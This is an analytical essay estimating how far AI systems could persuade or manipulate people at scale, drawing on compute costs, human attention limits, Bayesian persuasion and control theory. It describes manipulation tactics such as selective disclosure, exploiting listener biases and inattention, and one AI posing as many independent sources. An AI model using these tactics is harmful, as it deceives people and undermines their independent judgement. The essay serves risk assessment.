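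Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. In May it forecast that text-writing capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year. Filling everyone's waking hours would now take one and a half times the capacity of the Blackwell chips, but less than half of their capacity after one year of growth at that rate. Growth will probably slow, because Epoch expects the next generation of chips to bring a smaller improvement than Blackwell did.

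But other users want the same chips. Epoch put the growth in demand for tokens at about tenfold a year, and Google's figures show a nearly sevenfold rise in the year to May 2026, both well above the growth in supply. The New Indian Express quotes Pichai as saying that demand for Google's AI was "meaningfully exceeding available supply". Much of this demand comes from AI agents that write software, and some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. A persuader who pays a few cents per conversation can absorb a large price rise, but a free AI companion that spends hours a day with each user may become too expensive to run.

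Scarcity may therefore reduce the quality of the AI that most people talk to before it reduces the amount. Since October 2026, free Gemini accounts have had access only to Google's smallest model, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Google did not explain the change, so it is weak evidence of a shortage. Demand for computing power would be much greater if persuasion required long reasoning. A model that wrote 10,000 tokens of private reasoning before each of its six replies would write 27 times as many tokens. Even then, the Blackwell chips could finish one such conversation with everyone in about seven hours.

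Access to chips is also very unequal. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) notes that more than 70% of it is in the United States. These companies can refuse to serve a propagandist, and governments can restrict exports. But a persuader who runs a downloadable model needs little hardware. By Epoch's estimate, one rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 generates about 400,000 tokens a second. In four days it could write the AI's side of one conversation with each of 60 million people. Talking to all of them at once would take about 800 of the 48,000 racks sold by the end of 2025. Control over chips could keep an outsider from running a daily AI companion for everybody, but it would have to be almost perfect to prevent a single conversation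 with each voter in a country.

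## How much can a person take in?

However much text AI systems produce, people need time to read it. Herbert Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared information to rabbits, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). His neighbours bought their daughter two rabbits, one male and one female, and soon there were plenty of rabbits and a shortage of lettuce. Information uses up attention as rabbits use up lettuce, so the more information there is, the more people have to ration their attention.

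Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, also argued that the recipient pays most of the cost of information. He told his friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. At Kimi K2.6's price, generating the AI's six replies in a conversation costs just under a cent. The replies total 1,764 words and take about seven minutes to read. If the reader's time is worth $20 an hour, reading them costs $2.45, about 260 times as much as generating them. Since nearly all of the total is reading time, cheaper computing can hardly reduce it further.

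### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed nearly a century of measurements and estimated that people can take in and use about 10 bits of information per second. The senses collect about a billion bits per second. A single eye has 6 million cone cells, each able to transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion. Only about one in every 100 million bits that reach the senses affects what a person does.

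The estimate relies on entropy, which is the average uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits. A letter picked at random from the alphabet has an entropy of 4.7 bits. Letters in English text are much easier to guess, because few of them can follow "attenti", and they average only about 1 bit each. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second, so the rate is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

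Typists depend on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

The game of twenty questions leads to a similar estimate. One player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A well-chosen question halves the possibilities, so twenty can pick out one thing among 2²⁰, or about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the first player was choosing from roughly a million things, which is 20 bits. The choice takes a few seconds, so the player was thinking at 10 bits per second or less.

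The rate stays low even when hand movements aren't counted. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, the player studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it, so looking and moving happen separately. Champions take in only about 12 bits per second while they look.

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising ones and zeros (world record) | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
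| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube (champion) | 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Listening to a talk in English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (champion) | 2²²⁶ possible orders in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | Recordings in 17 languages | 39 |

The figure for speaking, 39 bits per second, comes from Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. Syllables carry from 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less. Reaching 39 bits per second takes nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, but only about five at 8 bits each. But this method leaves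 out much of what makes language predictable. Zheng and Meister's figure for listening to a talk is only 13 bits per second because they counted 1 bit per character, as they did for typing.

Their reading figure is probably too high for ordinary reading. They derived it from eye movements, assuming that the eye takes in seven to nine letters at each pause and pauses four or five times a second. That would mean reading 340 to 540 words a minute. People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to earlier research cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). At 1 bit per character, this is 20 bits per second. Speed readers can reach 700 words a minute, but they understand less.

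These numbers are approximate, though Zheng and Meister think many of their estimates are right to within a factor of two. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts the capacity of deliberate mental control even lower, at 3 to 4 bits per second. No plausible correction would bring people anywhere near the rate at which their senses take in information.

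Bits are also a poor measure of meaning. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that a short sentence can convey a lot because the speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation. "She said yes" has 12 characters, or roughly 12 bits, but it may tell a friend that two people are getting married.

### What critics accept

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he told the New York Times (Zimmer 2024). He and a colleague, Pruszynski, argue in a published comment that this control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. But he called the case for a low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Reading and weighing an argument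 are conscious tasks, so his objection does little to raise the limit on how much a persuader can convey.

A manipulator might try to avoid that channel by influencing people without their noticing. Zheng and Meister argued that the brain probably doesn't absorb large amounts of information unconsciously, using an old experiment on kittens. The kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual systems partly rewired themselves to match. Even if the rewiring was perfect, it recorded only that lines came from a 40-degree range of angles instead of the full 180, which is about 2 bits. This is some evidence against a large hidden channel for facts and ideas, but we can't infer much from it about whether an unnoticed cue can tip a decision, because that might take only a bit or two.

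Using several devices at once doesn't get around the limit either. People at a noisy party can follow one conversation but not all of them, and even chess grandmasters think through possible moves one at a time. If an AI addressed somebody through a phone, a television and a speaker at once, its messages would mostly compete with each other for that person's attention.

Some people hope that brain implants will remove the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister predict that an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink would let his brain communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate a telephone can already handle. Jiang thinks implants could bring real gains, but expects the benefits to diminish well before people can communicate many times faster.

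### A day's attention

At 10 bits per second, a person who is awake for 16 hours can take in:

10 bits × 57,600 seconds = 576,000 bits a day

That is 72 kilobytes, or the text of a novel of about 115,000 words. Ordinary reading speed would double that figure. Americans slept for just over nine hours a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so their daily total is slightly smaller, and they have already committed most of their waking hours.

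The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that people aged 15 and over had an average of 5.2 hours of leisure a day in 2025 and spent half of it watching television. The survey interviewed about 6,100 people, who described what they had done the day before. Between 2015 and 2025, average daily time spent on games and leisure computing, including social media, rose from 25 to 37 minutes, while socialising fell from 41 to 35. Reading took 16 minutes, according to the Bureau's *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026).

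Chatbots now take up about as much time as reading. EMARKETER's *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage* forecasts that the average American adult will spend 16 minutes a day on AI platforms in 2026, and the average adult user 32 minutes. Sixteen minutes is less than 2% of a 16-hour waking day, and much of that AI use is for writing, coding and research.

To spend an hour a day with an AI companion, the average American would have to give up well over a third of their television time, or more than all the time they spend socializing as a main activity. Giving up games, leisure computing and reading together would not free up an hour.

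The market research firm EMARKETER reports that people have added AI use without cutting back on other media, and that their total media use is 13 hours and 26 minutes a day. People who sleep nine hours and also work, cook and travel can fit that in only by doing several things at once. The firm advises advertisers to assume that viewers are looking at a second or third screen. So some of the new AI time probably came from work or rest, and some from paying less attention to something else.

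Overlapping use also explains why surveys disagree about social media. The American survey records only the main activity, so an evening of scrolling in front of the television may count entirely as television. Figures for platform use are much higher. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) reports that British adults spend four and a half hours a day online. About 2 hours and 18 minutes of that goes to services owned by Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, including 51 minutes on YouTube and 43 on Facebook and Messenger, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom finds Google and Meta dominate UK online time*. PPC Land's *Social media reaches 68.7% of global population* reports that the typical internet user worldwide spends more than two and a half hours a day on social and video platforms.

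If someone already spends two hours a day on a company's product, the company can use AI to change the content they get during those hours without needing more of their time.

### More content, less time for each item

If the total amount of attention is roughly fixed, producing more content should leave less for each item. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) tested this using 43 billion tweets. It listed the 50 most used hashtags, the topic labels users add to tweets, for every hour from 2013 to 2016. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags shared the list's 438,000 places a year (50 places × 24 hours × 365 days), an average of 17.5 hours each. By 2016, 36,703 hashtags shared them, and the average had fallen to 11.9 hours.

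The most popular hashtags reached about the same peak as before, but they rose and fell faster. The team found the same acceleration in film ticket sales, Google searches, Reddit comments and phrases from a century of books. They did not find it in Wikipedia visits or citations of scientific papers, perhaps because people use these to look for knowledge and not to keep up with what is popular.

To explain the pattern, they adapted equations that biologists use for species competing for food:

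growth of a topic = production rate × current volume × (1 − saturation − competition)

Saturation is boredom with the topic, which increases with the number of recent posts people have consumed about it. Competition increases with the volume of posts about everything else. In the simplest case, with a single topic and an audience that never forgets, doubling the shared rate at which people produce and consume posts halves the time the topic takes to rise and fall but leaves its peak equally high. With only this rate changed, the full model reproduced the changes on Twitter, where the weekly number of tweets containing top hashtags had doubled from two to four million.

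A model that fits the data well doesn't prove that the extra content caused the change. Twitter's users and design were also changing, and the data end years before AI could write convincing posts. But if the model is right, a persuader who floods a platform with AI content shortens the time that every topic holds public attention, including the persuader's own. This would hurt a campaign that needs the public to follow a complicated issue for months. It would matter much less to somebody spreading a rumour the day before an election, who needs only a brief peak in attention.

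### What a narrow channel prevents

People take in information slowly, but this doesn't prevent an AI from having much influence on a single decision. A choice between two options contains at most 1 bit, which a person can take in within a tenth of a second. If someone was already 90% likely to vote for one party, their vote contains only about half a bit. Changing that vote may take hours of argument, or be impossible, but the person's loyalties or doubts would be the reason, not a lack of bandwidth. Capacity can limit a persuader in mathematical models, but an ordinary conversation can carry far more information than a yes-or-no choice requires.

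A listener's slowness can even help the persuader. Herbert Simon observed that people sometimes listen patiently to a fast talker because they can't find the flaw in the argument until the next day. His father taught him the rule "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." The rule would also suit a chat with an AI that cites many facts. If each claim took three minutes to check, twenty claims would take an hour to check and seven minutes to read.

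Reading time limits how many separate subjects an AI can raise with one person. Someone who spent all 16 waking hours reading the AI's side of six-reply conversations would get through about 130, with no time to reply, eat or work. The average American spends 16 minutes a day with AI, enough to read two. This limits a persuader's influence on each person more than its influence on a population, because it can raise a different subject with everyone. In a country of 60 million, two conversations each would still allow 120 million attempts a day.

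A persuader can also get around the limit by influencing a decision that settles many others, such as which assistant somebody relies on for news. Herbert Simon argued that an information system saves its users attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An assistant that summarizes a hundred 1,000-word articles in 240 words replaces about seven hours of reading with one minute. It also chooses what the user sees, since the summary is only about a quarter of one percent as long as the articles. As attention becomes scarcer, people have more reason to let an assistant make that choice in exchange for the time it saves.

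## What theory says a persuader can achieve

A vote or a purchase contains so little information that how slowly people read hardly protects them from being influenced. Good judgement might protect them better. Economists have worked out how much a persuader can gain when the listener reasons perfectly and knows both what the persuader wants and how the persuader gathers evidence. The persuader can still gain a surprising amount, but only up to a limit that greater skill cannot raise.

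### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts anyone she thinks is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full results. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and why.

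The judge acquits everybody if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts only the guilty 30% if he uncovers the whole truth. His best design gets twice as many convictions as the whole truth would. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. An implicated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that half of them are innocent.

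He can't do better because the judge follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule requires her beliefs after the investigation to average out to the belief she started with:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

If she expected the evidence to make her more suspicious on average, she should already be more suspicious. Now suppose she convicts a share q of defendants. Her belief is at least 50% for each of them and at least zero for everyone else, so the average is at least 0.5q. Since the average must be 30%, q can't exceed 60%. The same argument gives a general limit for any listener who starts below the level of belief needed to act:

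largest share of cases in which the listener acts = starting belief ÷ belief needed to act

| Share of defendants who are guilty | Convictions if the judge learns the whole truth | Most convictions if she needs 50% belief | Most convictions if she needs 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| 45% | 45% | 90% | 50% |

A persuader gains most from listeners who are already close to acting, and little from cautious ones. Someone who is almost sure that an act would be a disaster, and who would need to be nearly certain that it wouldn't be before doing it, is almost impossible to persuade. This fits Bryan Caplan's intuition that no ten words could make him kill himself.

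The prosecutor benefits only because a small change in the judge's belief can change the verdict. If she instead awarded damages in proportion to her belief, he could not change the average award. His best design also leaves her only just convinced enough to convict, because confidence beyond the 50% she requires would gain him nothing. A rival could therefore easily win back people persuaded this way.

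The assumption that the prosecutor must report whatever he finds nearly holds in some real cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the examples of drug trials that researchers must register in advance, and public taste tests. They also prove that no other form of communication would get the prosecutor more from the same judge. The proof covers lying, as long as the judge knows how he decides when to lie, because she then discounts what he tells her. It doesn't cover bribes or threats, which change what the judge stands to gain or lose.

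Intelligence still matters for finding evidence. Suppose the prosecutor's only test is right 70% of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. It implicates 21 of the 30 guilty defendants and 21 of the 70 innocent ones, so the judge convicts 42. With any less accurate test, an implicated defendant would be less than 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge would convict nobody. A brilliant investigator with a perfect test could get 60 convictions, but a far more intelligent one could get no more than that.

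### Persuading through a narrow channel

The judge also needs very little information. Before the investigation, her uncertainty about a defendant has an entropy of 0.881 bits. Afterwards, she is evenly divided about the 60% whom the evidence implicates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty each, and certain about the rest. That averages 0.6 bits. The evidence therefore carries:

0.881 − 0.6 = 0.281 bits per defendant

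This difference is the mutual information between the evidence and the defendant's guilt, which is the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. For a hundred defendants it comes to about 28 bits, which someone taking in 10 bits per second could absorb in three seconds.

*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) studies a persuader who has to use a channel that may be too narrow or too noisy. Channel capacity is the most information a channel can carry reliably. The paper proves that the persuader can do no better than the best design whose mutual information fits within the capacity available for each decision. If there are many similar decisions to influence, the persuader can get as close to this limit as they like.

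By this formula, narrowing the channel reduces the prosecutor's conviction rate less than proportionally, because the first fraction of a bit adds the most convictions. With half of the 0.281 bits, he can still get about 49% of defendants convicted. With a tenth, he can get about 18%, which is nearly a third of his maximum.

Reaching these figures takes clever coding. In Le Treust and Tomala's own example, a firm presents many projects to investors. Half the projects are good, but the investors approve only those that seem at least 87.5% likely to be good. With unlimited time, the firm can get 57% approved. Suppose it has only enough time for half as many yes-or-no messages as there are projects:

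- If it presents half the projects and ignores the rest, the investors approve 29%.
- If it uses one message for each pair of projects, they approve 33%. The message is favourable whenever both projects are good and one time in six when only one is.
- If it combines a large number of projects in the best possible way, they approve almost 52%.

Halving the number of messages therefore lowers a skilled persuader's approval rate by only about five percentage points, but halves a clumsy persuader's approvals. An AI might well be better than people at encoding information this compactly, although a human listener would also have to decode it.

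Noise limits a persuader more when they send one message than when they send many. If the investors misunderstand a quarter of the messages, one favourable message can't raise their belief above 75%, so they approve nothing. But if the firm can send one message per project and spreads its information about many projects across all the messages, it can still get almost 30% of the projects approved. Similarly, a long campaign may influence a distracted listener even if a single remark would not.

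Some channels are narrow in a different way, because they allow only a few distinct messages. A bank's rating system may have seven grades, however much its loan officers know. In Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, the persuader can choose from only k different messages. They prove that allowing one more adds at most this fraction of what the persuader could already achieve:

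largest possible gain = 2 ÷ (k − 1)

If the persuader's worst outcome counts as zero, going from two messages to three could at most triple the persuader's result, going from three to four could at most double it, and going from 20 to 21 could add at most about 11%.

The proof limits what an extra message can add by limiting what is lost when two messages are merged. Suppose the persuader has ten messages and must merge two. There are 45 possible pairs, and each message belongs to nine of them, or one fifth. The average merger therefore loses at most a fifth of the persuader's payoff, so at least one merger loses no more than that. Going from nine messages to ten can then add at most a quarter to the payoff, as the formula gives.

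An invented shop illustrates this limit. It sells eight products, each equally likely to be the right one for a given customer, and customers buy only when practically certain that a product is right for them. With two possible messages, one recommending a kettle and one recommending nothing, the shop sells to an eighth of its customers. Each extra message adds another eighth, up to the seventh. The eighth adds a quarter, because the shop then has a message for every product and no longer needs the one that recommends nothing. That raises sales by a third, the most the theorem allows.

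A persuader needs only two messages to influence a yes-or-no choice, however many words each message takes. Having more messages helps when the listener is choosing among many options, such as which product to buy or which career to follow. The theorem covers only what the listener learns, so it doesn't limit how far an orator can move people without informing them.

### When the listener can look away

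The judge gains nothing by listening to the prosecutor. Without his evidence she acquits everybody and is right about 70 defendants in 100. With it she convicts 60, half of them wrongly, and acquits 40 correctly, so she is again right about 70. If listening takes any effort, she is better off not listening, which is a problem for the prosecutor that the basic model leaves out.

To get the judge to listen, the prosecutor has to give her more useful information. Each innocent person he clears instead of implicating gives her one more correct verdict and reduces his convictions by one. If she will listen only for at least ten extra correct verdicts, he can get 50 convictions. If she requires 30, he has to tell her the whole truth. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) studies a more general version, in which the evidence offered affects how much effort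 the listener puts into attending to it.

Being able to look away protects people only if they judge a source by what they learn from it. It does less for someone who opens an app out of habit or for fun. It also doesn't do much for users of an assistant like the one Barnes imagined, because the assistant's good everyday answers may keep them listening even if its political answers are worth nothing to them.

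Scarce attention can be a reason to withhold information even from somebody you want to help. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model a well-meaning adviser whose listener finds information tiring to process. They prove that telling the listener everything is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue. With several issues, the adviser may do better by leaving some things out so that the listener attends to the rest.

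The team gives an example in Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei's *Optimal Attention Management* (2020). A teacher prepares a student for an exam in which each statement is false (−1), uncertain (0) or true (1). The student can answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks according to the square of the error. Learning has a cost, which rises with the square of the change in the student's beliefs. The student is willing to learn the difference between two messages only if:

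change in answer ≥ √(cost of attention) × change in beliefs

Going from "uncertain" to "true" changes the answer by 1 and going from "false" to "true" changes it by 2, but both change the student's beliefs by the same distance, √2. The student will therefore learn the full three-way answer key only if the effort of paying attention is at most 0.5, but will learn to tell true from false if it is at most 2. Between these levels, a teacher who hands over the full key loses part of the student's attention. Near the lower level, she should present some true and false statements as uncertain. Near the higher level, she should exaggerate by presenting uncertain statements as leaning toward true or false.

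Even an honest assistant that summarises the news would have to simplify like this, so an omission or exaggeration isn't proof of manipulation. A dishonest assistant can also omit and exaggerate. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019), a persuader whose aims conflict with the listener's can use detailed messages to exploit inattention, so that the listener makes mistakes that suit the persuader.

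### Finding the right facts

So far the persuader has always known the best thing to say. Wojtowicz asked how hard it is to find. In his version, a persuader has a list of facts and wants a listener to believe some claim. The persuader knows how probable the listener considers every combination of facts, and has to answer one question:

Is there a selection of the facts that raises the listener's belief in the claim to at least a given level?

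Checking a proposed selection is easy. You divide the probability that the claim and the selected facts are all true by the probability that the selected facts are true, and compare the result with the target. Finding a selection is harder because one fact can change how much another matters. A suspect's purchase of a ladder hardly matters until you hear that the burglar came in through an upstairs window. A persuader therefore can't always find the best selection by rating each fact separately. With 20 facts there are about a million possible selections, and with 100 there are more than 10³⁰.

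Wojtowicz proved that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. A method that solved any NP-complete problem quickly in every case could be adapted to solve all the others quickly too. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists.

His theorem is true, but his printed proof has a gap. The puzzles he constructs to show that the problem is hard are easy, because reporting every fact is always the best choice in them. One can prove the theorem by building hard puzzles from set cover, another NP-complete problem, instead. For example, a lawyer might have to dispel 100 doubts. Each witness dispels some of them but also makes the jury a little less sympathetic to the client, so the lawyer needs the fewest witnesses who together dispel every doubt. No known method always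 finds that group quickly when there are many doubts and witnesses.

If a persuader tries every possible selection of facts, each extra fact doubles the work. A computer that checks a billion selections a second needs one second for 30 facts and 37 years for 60. With a million times more computing power, 60 facts take 19 minutes but 80 take 38 years, so the increase lets the persuader handle only 20 more facts in about the same time.

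The theorem is a much weaker obstacle to superpersuasion than it looks, because it concerns the worst case and many real cases are easy. If each fact counts for or against the claim regardless of the other facts, the persuader can just report the favourable ones. A persuader can also settle for a good selection instead of the best one. For example, the lawyer could keep calling whichever witness dispels the most remaining doubts. For 100 doubts, this never takes more than about five times the smallest possible number of witnesses, and it often takes far fewer. Finding mathematical proofs is hard in the same sense, but people and AI systems regularly find new ones.

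Wojtowicz assumes the persuader has a complete description of what the listener believes, and a faster search can't supply one. If the description is wrong, even a perfect search will find the argument that best persuades someone with different beliefs.

### Listeners who make mistakes

The listener in Wojtowicz's model takes the reported facts at face value and never considers what the persuader left out, whereas the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows exactly how the prosecutor works. Suppose there are 20 equally good studies of a claim, ten for and ten against. Each favourable study should double the odds that the claim is true, and each unfavourable one should halve them. A persuader reports only the ten favourable studies. A trusting listener who starts at even odds ends at 1,024 to 1, or 99.9% confidence. A listener who knows that there were 20 studies, and that the persuader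 hides unfavourable ones, works out the missing results and stays at 50%.

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) models a judge who pays too little attention to how common guilt is, a well-known bias that also lets the prosecutor exceed the 60% limit. Suppose she gives the 30% figure half its proper weight, which in the paper's formula means taking the square root of the odds. She then treats a typical defendant as about 40% likely to be guilty, and the prosecutor can get 76% of defendants convicted. If he first sends her a report containing no information, she underweights the starting figure a second time, and he can reach 87%. Few real judges would react to an empty report this way, but the example shows that a persuader can exploit timing. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025), sending information in stages never helps the persuader if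 the listener follows Bayes' rule, but can help if the listener is biased.

Bias can also protect people. If the judge gave the 30% figure twice its proper weight, as a stubborn person might, the prosecutor's best result would fall to 43%.

A persuader who controls several sources can do much more than one who controls a single source. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, models a listener who treats related sources as independent. A claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the persuader wants the listener to be at least two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. With one source, whose accuracy the listener knows, the persuader succeeds at most a third of the time.

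With ten sources, the persuader can mislead the listener two thirds of the time. When the claim is true, the persuader has all ten sources endorse it a third of the time and only four endorse it the rest of the time. Each source still endorses a true claim 60% of the time (1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 40%), so anyone who checks its record will find it as accurate as promised. When the listener sees four sources for the claim and six against, and thinks they are independent, the listener becomes 69% confident that the claim is false. When the claim is false, the persuader reverses the pattern. As the number of sources grows, the success rate approaches 100%.

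Levy and her colleagues call this a worst case because their listener never suspects any connection. A listener who knew the scheme would always learn the truth, since exactly four endorsements out of ten occur only when the claim is true. One AI could easily write for ten accounts that seem unrelated, so finding out which accounts share an author may protect people better than checking whether each account is accurate.

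These models set no limit on what successful deception can achieve. If the prosecutor can forge evidence and the judge never suspects it, she gets every defendant convicted. The 60% limit therefore depends on what she knows about him, and an AI could exceed it by learning more about its listeners than they know about it.

Language models can already learn this kind of strategy. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built debates on the prosecutor model and found that stronger language models gained more by choosing what to reveal. After training by trial and error, a small model with about 3 billion parameters came close to much larger ones. But the audience was another language model, and the 45 people in the study only judged whether its reactions were reasonable, so the results are weak evidence about persuading humans.

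If real people behave like the judge, a chatbot that argues for randomly chosen sides of many questions should not move their average belief towards its side, provided they know the sides are random. It may persuade them on one question where the facts happen to favour its side, but over many questions the gains and losses should cancel. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, people did move, on average, towards the side the model took. They either expected weaker evidence than they got, or made too little allowance for the model's selective use of evidence and its errors. In both cases the 60% limit doesn't protect them.

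## What limits steering many people at once?

When a persuader addresses a whole population, a message that wins over one person may put off another, and people influence each other after hearing it. Neither problem arises with a single listener. Engineers face similar problems when they steer machines whose exact state they can't see, and they can use control theory to calculate how much information a controller needs.

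### What a controller has to know

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit for anything that steers a system:

uncertainty removed ≤ most that blind control can remove + information about the system's state

Blind control means acting the same way whatever state the system is in, as a timer does when it turns on the heating at six o'clock. A thermostat isn't blind, because it measures the room's temperature first. Each bit of information a controller gathers lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what blind control could remove.

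Suppose half of a population likes tradition and the other half likes novelty. A campaign has two messages for the same policy. One presents the policy as traditional, which attracts the first group and repels the second. The other presents it as new, which has the opposite effect. If the campaign sends the same message to everybody, half the people end up in favour and half against. That leaves a full bit of uncertainty about each person's opinion, so the message has removed none. If the campaign knows which group each person belongs to and sends them the message that suits them, everybody ends up in favour and no uncertainty remains.

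Real campaigns would sometimes get a person's type wrong. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd analyze a case with the same structure, in which a controller reads a bit imperfectly and can only keep or flip it. If the controller misreads one bit in five, it removes 0.278 bits of uncertainty and leaves 0.722.

| Share of people whose type the campaign gets wrong | Share who end up in favour | Uncertainty removed per person (bits) |
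|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.029 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.278 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.531 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 |

The first few hundredths of a bit raise support more than the same amount added later. With 0.029 bits per person, the campaign turns an even split into a lead of 60 to 40. For small amounts of information, the gain in support grows with the square root of the information, so a quarter of the information gives half the gain. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) reports a similar square-root limit for a device that pushes microscopic particles in one direction.

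The campaign needs this information only because each of its messages repels some people. If it could send everyone a message that both types liked, it could remove the whole bit without knowing anyone's type. The owner of a popular assistant might not even need such a message if it could leave the rival policy out of every answer. The theorem therefore restricts persuaders who must tailor their messages much more than those who control what everyone sees.

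An older rule, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, concerns how many different actions a controller has. A driver needs brakes for a pedestrian and wipers for rain, and no amount of braking will clear the windscreen. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − buffering

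Variety is the number of possibilities, measured in bits, and buffering is any reduction in variety that happens without the controller choosing a response. If people came in eight equally common types (3 bits) that each needed their own message, and a campaign had only two messages (1 bit), then without buffering at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits of variety would remain.

*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) connects the two results by rewriting Ashby's law in terms of entropy. In this form, control depends on how much information the controller's responses carry about the disturbances, not on how many responses it has. This matters for AI because a language model can easily write a million different messages, but sending them to people at random would do no better than sending a single message.

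### Keeping the information current

Storage is no obstacle, since one bit about each of the world's 8.2 billion people takes up about a gigabyte, which fits on any modern phone. The difficulty is learning what each person's bit should be and keeping it correct as people change.

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, calculate how much a controller must keep learning to hold a changeable system in place. Their answer is that it must learn at least as fast as the system would become more uncertain if the controller stopped. For a bit that flips at random, this gives:

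bits per year ≥ (2p − 1) × flips per year × log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the share of time the bit spends in the desired state. Suppose people left alone would switch between supporting and opposing a policy once a year on average, and a persuader wants to keep 90% of them in favour. The persuader needs at least 2.5 bits of information per person per year, or 2.6 gigabytes per year for everyone in the world. At 10 bits per second, a person could supply those 2.5 bits in a quarter of a second.

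| Share the persuader keeps in favour | Minimum information for the world, per year | Average time it can take to win back someone who switches |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 GB | 2 years |
| 80% | 1.2 GB | 4 months |
| 90% | 2.6 GB | 6.5 weeks |
| 99% | 6.7 GB | 4 days |

The last column shows the number of persuasions needed, which is a much harder requirement to meet than the amount of data. In a country of 60 million people, holding support at 90% would take 48 million successful persuasions a year. This assumes that the persuader never accidentally drives a supporter away and can change a person's mind whenever it chooses. Opinions that rarely change take less work to maintain, but they are usually harder to change in the first place.

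Watching people more closely doesn't always help either. Cao and Feito explain in their review that when a controller acts repeatedly, only information it doesn't already have reduces uncertainty further. A hundred more posts from somebody whose politics are already obvious may add almost nothing. Leighton and colleagues' bound covers only holding a system steady. They leave for future work the problem of moving it by a deadline, as a campaign before an election must.

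### How predictable are people?

The campaign in the example would do well if it could guess people's types with 80% accuracy. Attempts to predict people's lives suggest this may be difficult. In the Fragile Families challenge, 160 teams used a detailed survey of American children and their families, from birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15. According to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the best predictions were only slightly better than a simple model's. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports top scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent lost their job, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone.

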